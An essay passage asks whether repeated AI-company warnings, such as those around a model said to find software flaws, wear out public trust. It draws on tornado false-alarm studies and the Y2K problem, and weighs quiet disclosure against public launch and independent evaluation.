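The polls show no sign that people are tired of the subject of AI danger. Nearly three quarters of Americans were still concerned about human survival in September 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% held that view in October, close to the two thirds Pew had found in February. But people could be tired of companies' warnings and still worry about AI. The conservatives in Engagious's focus groups fit that description, although they may never have trusted the executives.

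#### False alarms in weather forecasting

Meteorologists have studied a similar problem with tornado warnings. In the United States, about 75% of these warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019). If false alarms quickly made people stop listening, few Americans would still take shelter.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths. They compared tornadoes across the country from 1986 to 2004, allowing for other differences between them. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between areas, a tornado could be expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more. Simmons and Sutter inferred that people in those areas responded less to warnings, but they measured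 casualties rather than behavior.

Lim and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion from four surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. People's estimates of how often warnings were false were unrelated to the actual false alarm ratio in their county, and that ratio did not predict whether they would take protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they would act. People may act differently in an emergency than they say they would in a survey, which could partly explain why these findings conflict with the casualty figures.

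In a laboratory study, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a forecasting aid. Telling them the probability of freezing improved their decisions and made them follow the advice more often. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not significantly improve either. A company that said how likely it thought serious misuse was, and over what period, might likewise keep more of its credibility if none occurred.

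This research suggests that false alarms sometimes reduce people's response to warnings but do not eliminate it. It is an imperfect guide to AI. AI companies sell the technology they warn about, so the public has more reason to suspect their motives than those of the National Weather Service. Residents know what to do when they hear a tornado warning, and can usually find out within an hour or so whether it was right. An ordinary person who reads that a model can attack software can do little except install updates, and may never learn whether the danger was real. AI companies also issue far fewer warnings, and there is no agreed definition of a false one. Distrust of the speaker is therefore probably a bigger problem for AI companies than for forecasters, and the weather studies do not measure it.

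### When prevention makes a warning look false

Warnings about software flaws can prevent the attacks they predict, which makes their accuracy harder to check afterwards than that of a tornado warning, since taking shelter does not stop a tornado. Suppose that attackers would have used 100 of the flaws a model found, and defenders fix 95 of them in time. The public sees five attacks instead of 100 and may reasonably wonder whether the warning was exaggerated.

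The best-known example is the year 2000 problem. Programmers spent years correcting software that stored only the last two digits of the year. Few serious failures followed, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated. The repairs certainly prevented some failures, but countries that spent much less also had few problems, so it is still hard to say how much of the work was necessary.

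Project Glasswing has the same difficulty, because its partners have fixed flaws that nobody will now exploit. The better they do this work, the less visible evidence there is for the original warning. But a company could misuse this argument to excuse any failed prediction. Neither a wave of attacks nor the absence of one is evidence for a warning if both would be counted as confirming it.

People can assess a warning using evidence that doesn't depend on a disaster. Engineers can publish the flaws after fixing them, so that outsiders can judge how serious they were. The hashes that Anthropic released in April can prove that it knew of particular flaws at the time. Researchers can also compare attacks on organizations that installed the fixes with attacks on similar ones that did not. This evidence can distinguish a successful warning from an unfounded one, although it doesn't give an exact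 count of the attacks that defenders prevented.

### Whether companies should warn people who will not believe them

If warnings use up public patience, a company might save them for the most serious dangers. The main objection is that safety rules in other industries depend on companies reporting problems before they have conclusive proof, since waiting until everyone will believe them may mean waiting for an accident. An airline that finds a possible crack in a wing should tell the regulator even if passengers would think it was exaggerating.

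Governments, banks and software makers can act on a warning that most newspaper readers dismiss, even without being convinced that it is true. Suppose a bank can spend $2.5 million to prevent an attack that would cost it $10 million. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of the attack is above 25%. A bank that thought the chance was 20% would do nothing, but if it read the AI company's announcement with suspicion and still raised its estimate to 31%, it should pay for the protection.

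Critics of the Mythos launch reply that Anthropic could have warned these people with much less publicity. It could have formed its partnerships quietly and let the UK AI Security Institute publish its evaluation first, as the institute does for other models. This is a fair criticism of how Anthropic announced the model, but a quiet approach has drawbacks too. Dozens of organizations had access to the model, so news of it would probably have leaked, and a secret program to find flaws in the world's software might have looked worse than a heavily publicized one. Smaller companies and volunteer programmers outside the program would also have learned of the danger later.

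Outside confirmation won't persuade everyone, since some people suspect that evaluators are too close to the companies they assess. The case for it is still strong, because an evaluator has less to gain from a false alarm than the company does. When a danger is urgent, a company should immediately tell the government and the people who can fix the problem, without waiting for an evaluator to finish. It can usually delay a public launch by a few weeks to get an independent test and a comparison with rival models. If attackers may already be using the ability, it should warn the public at once and say which parts of the claim nobody outside the company has checked.
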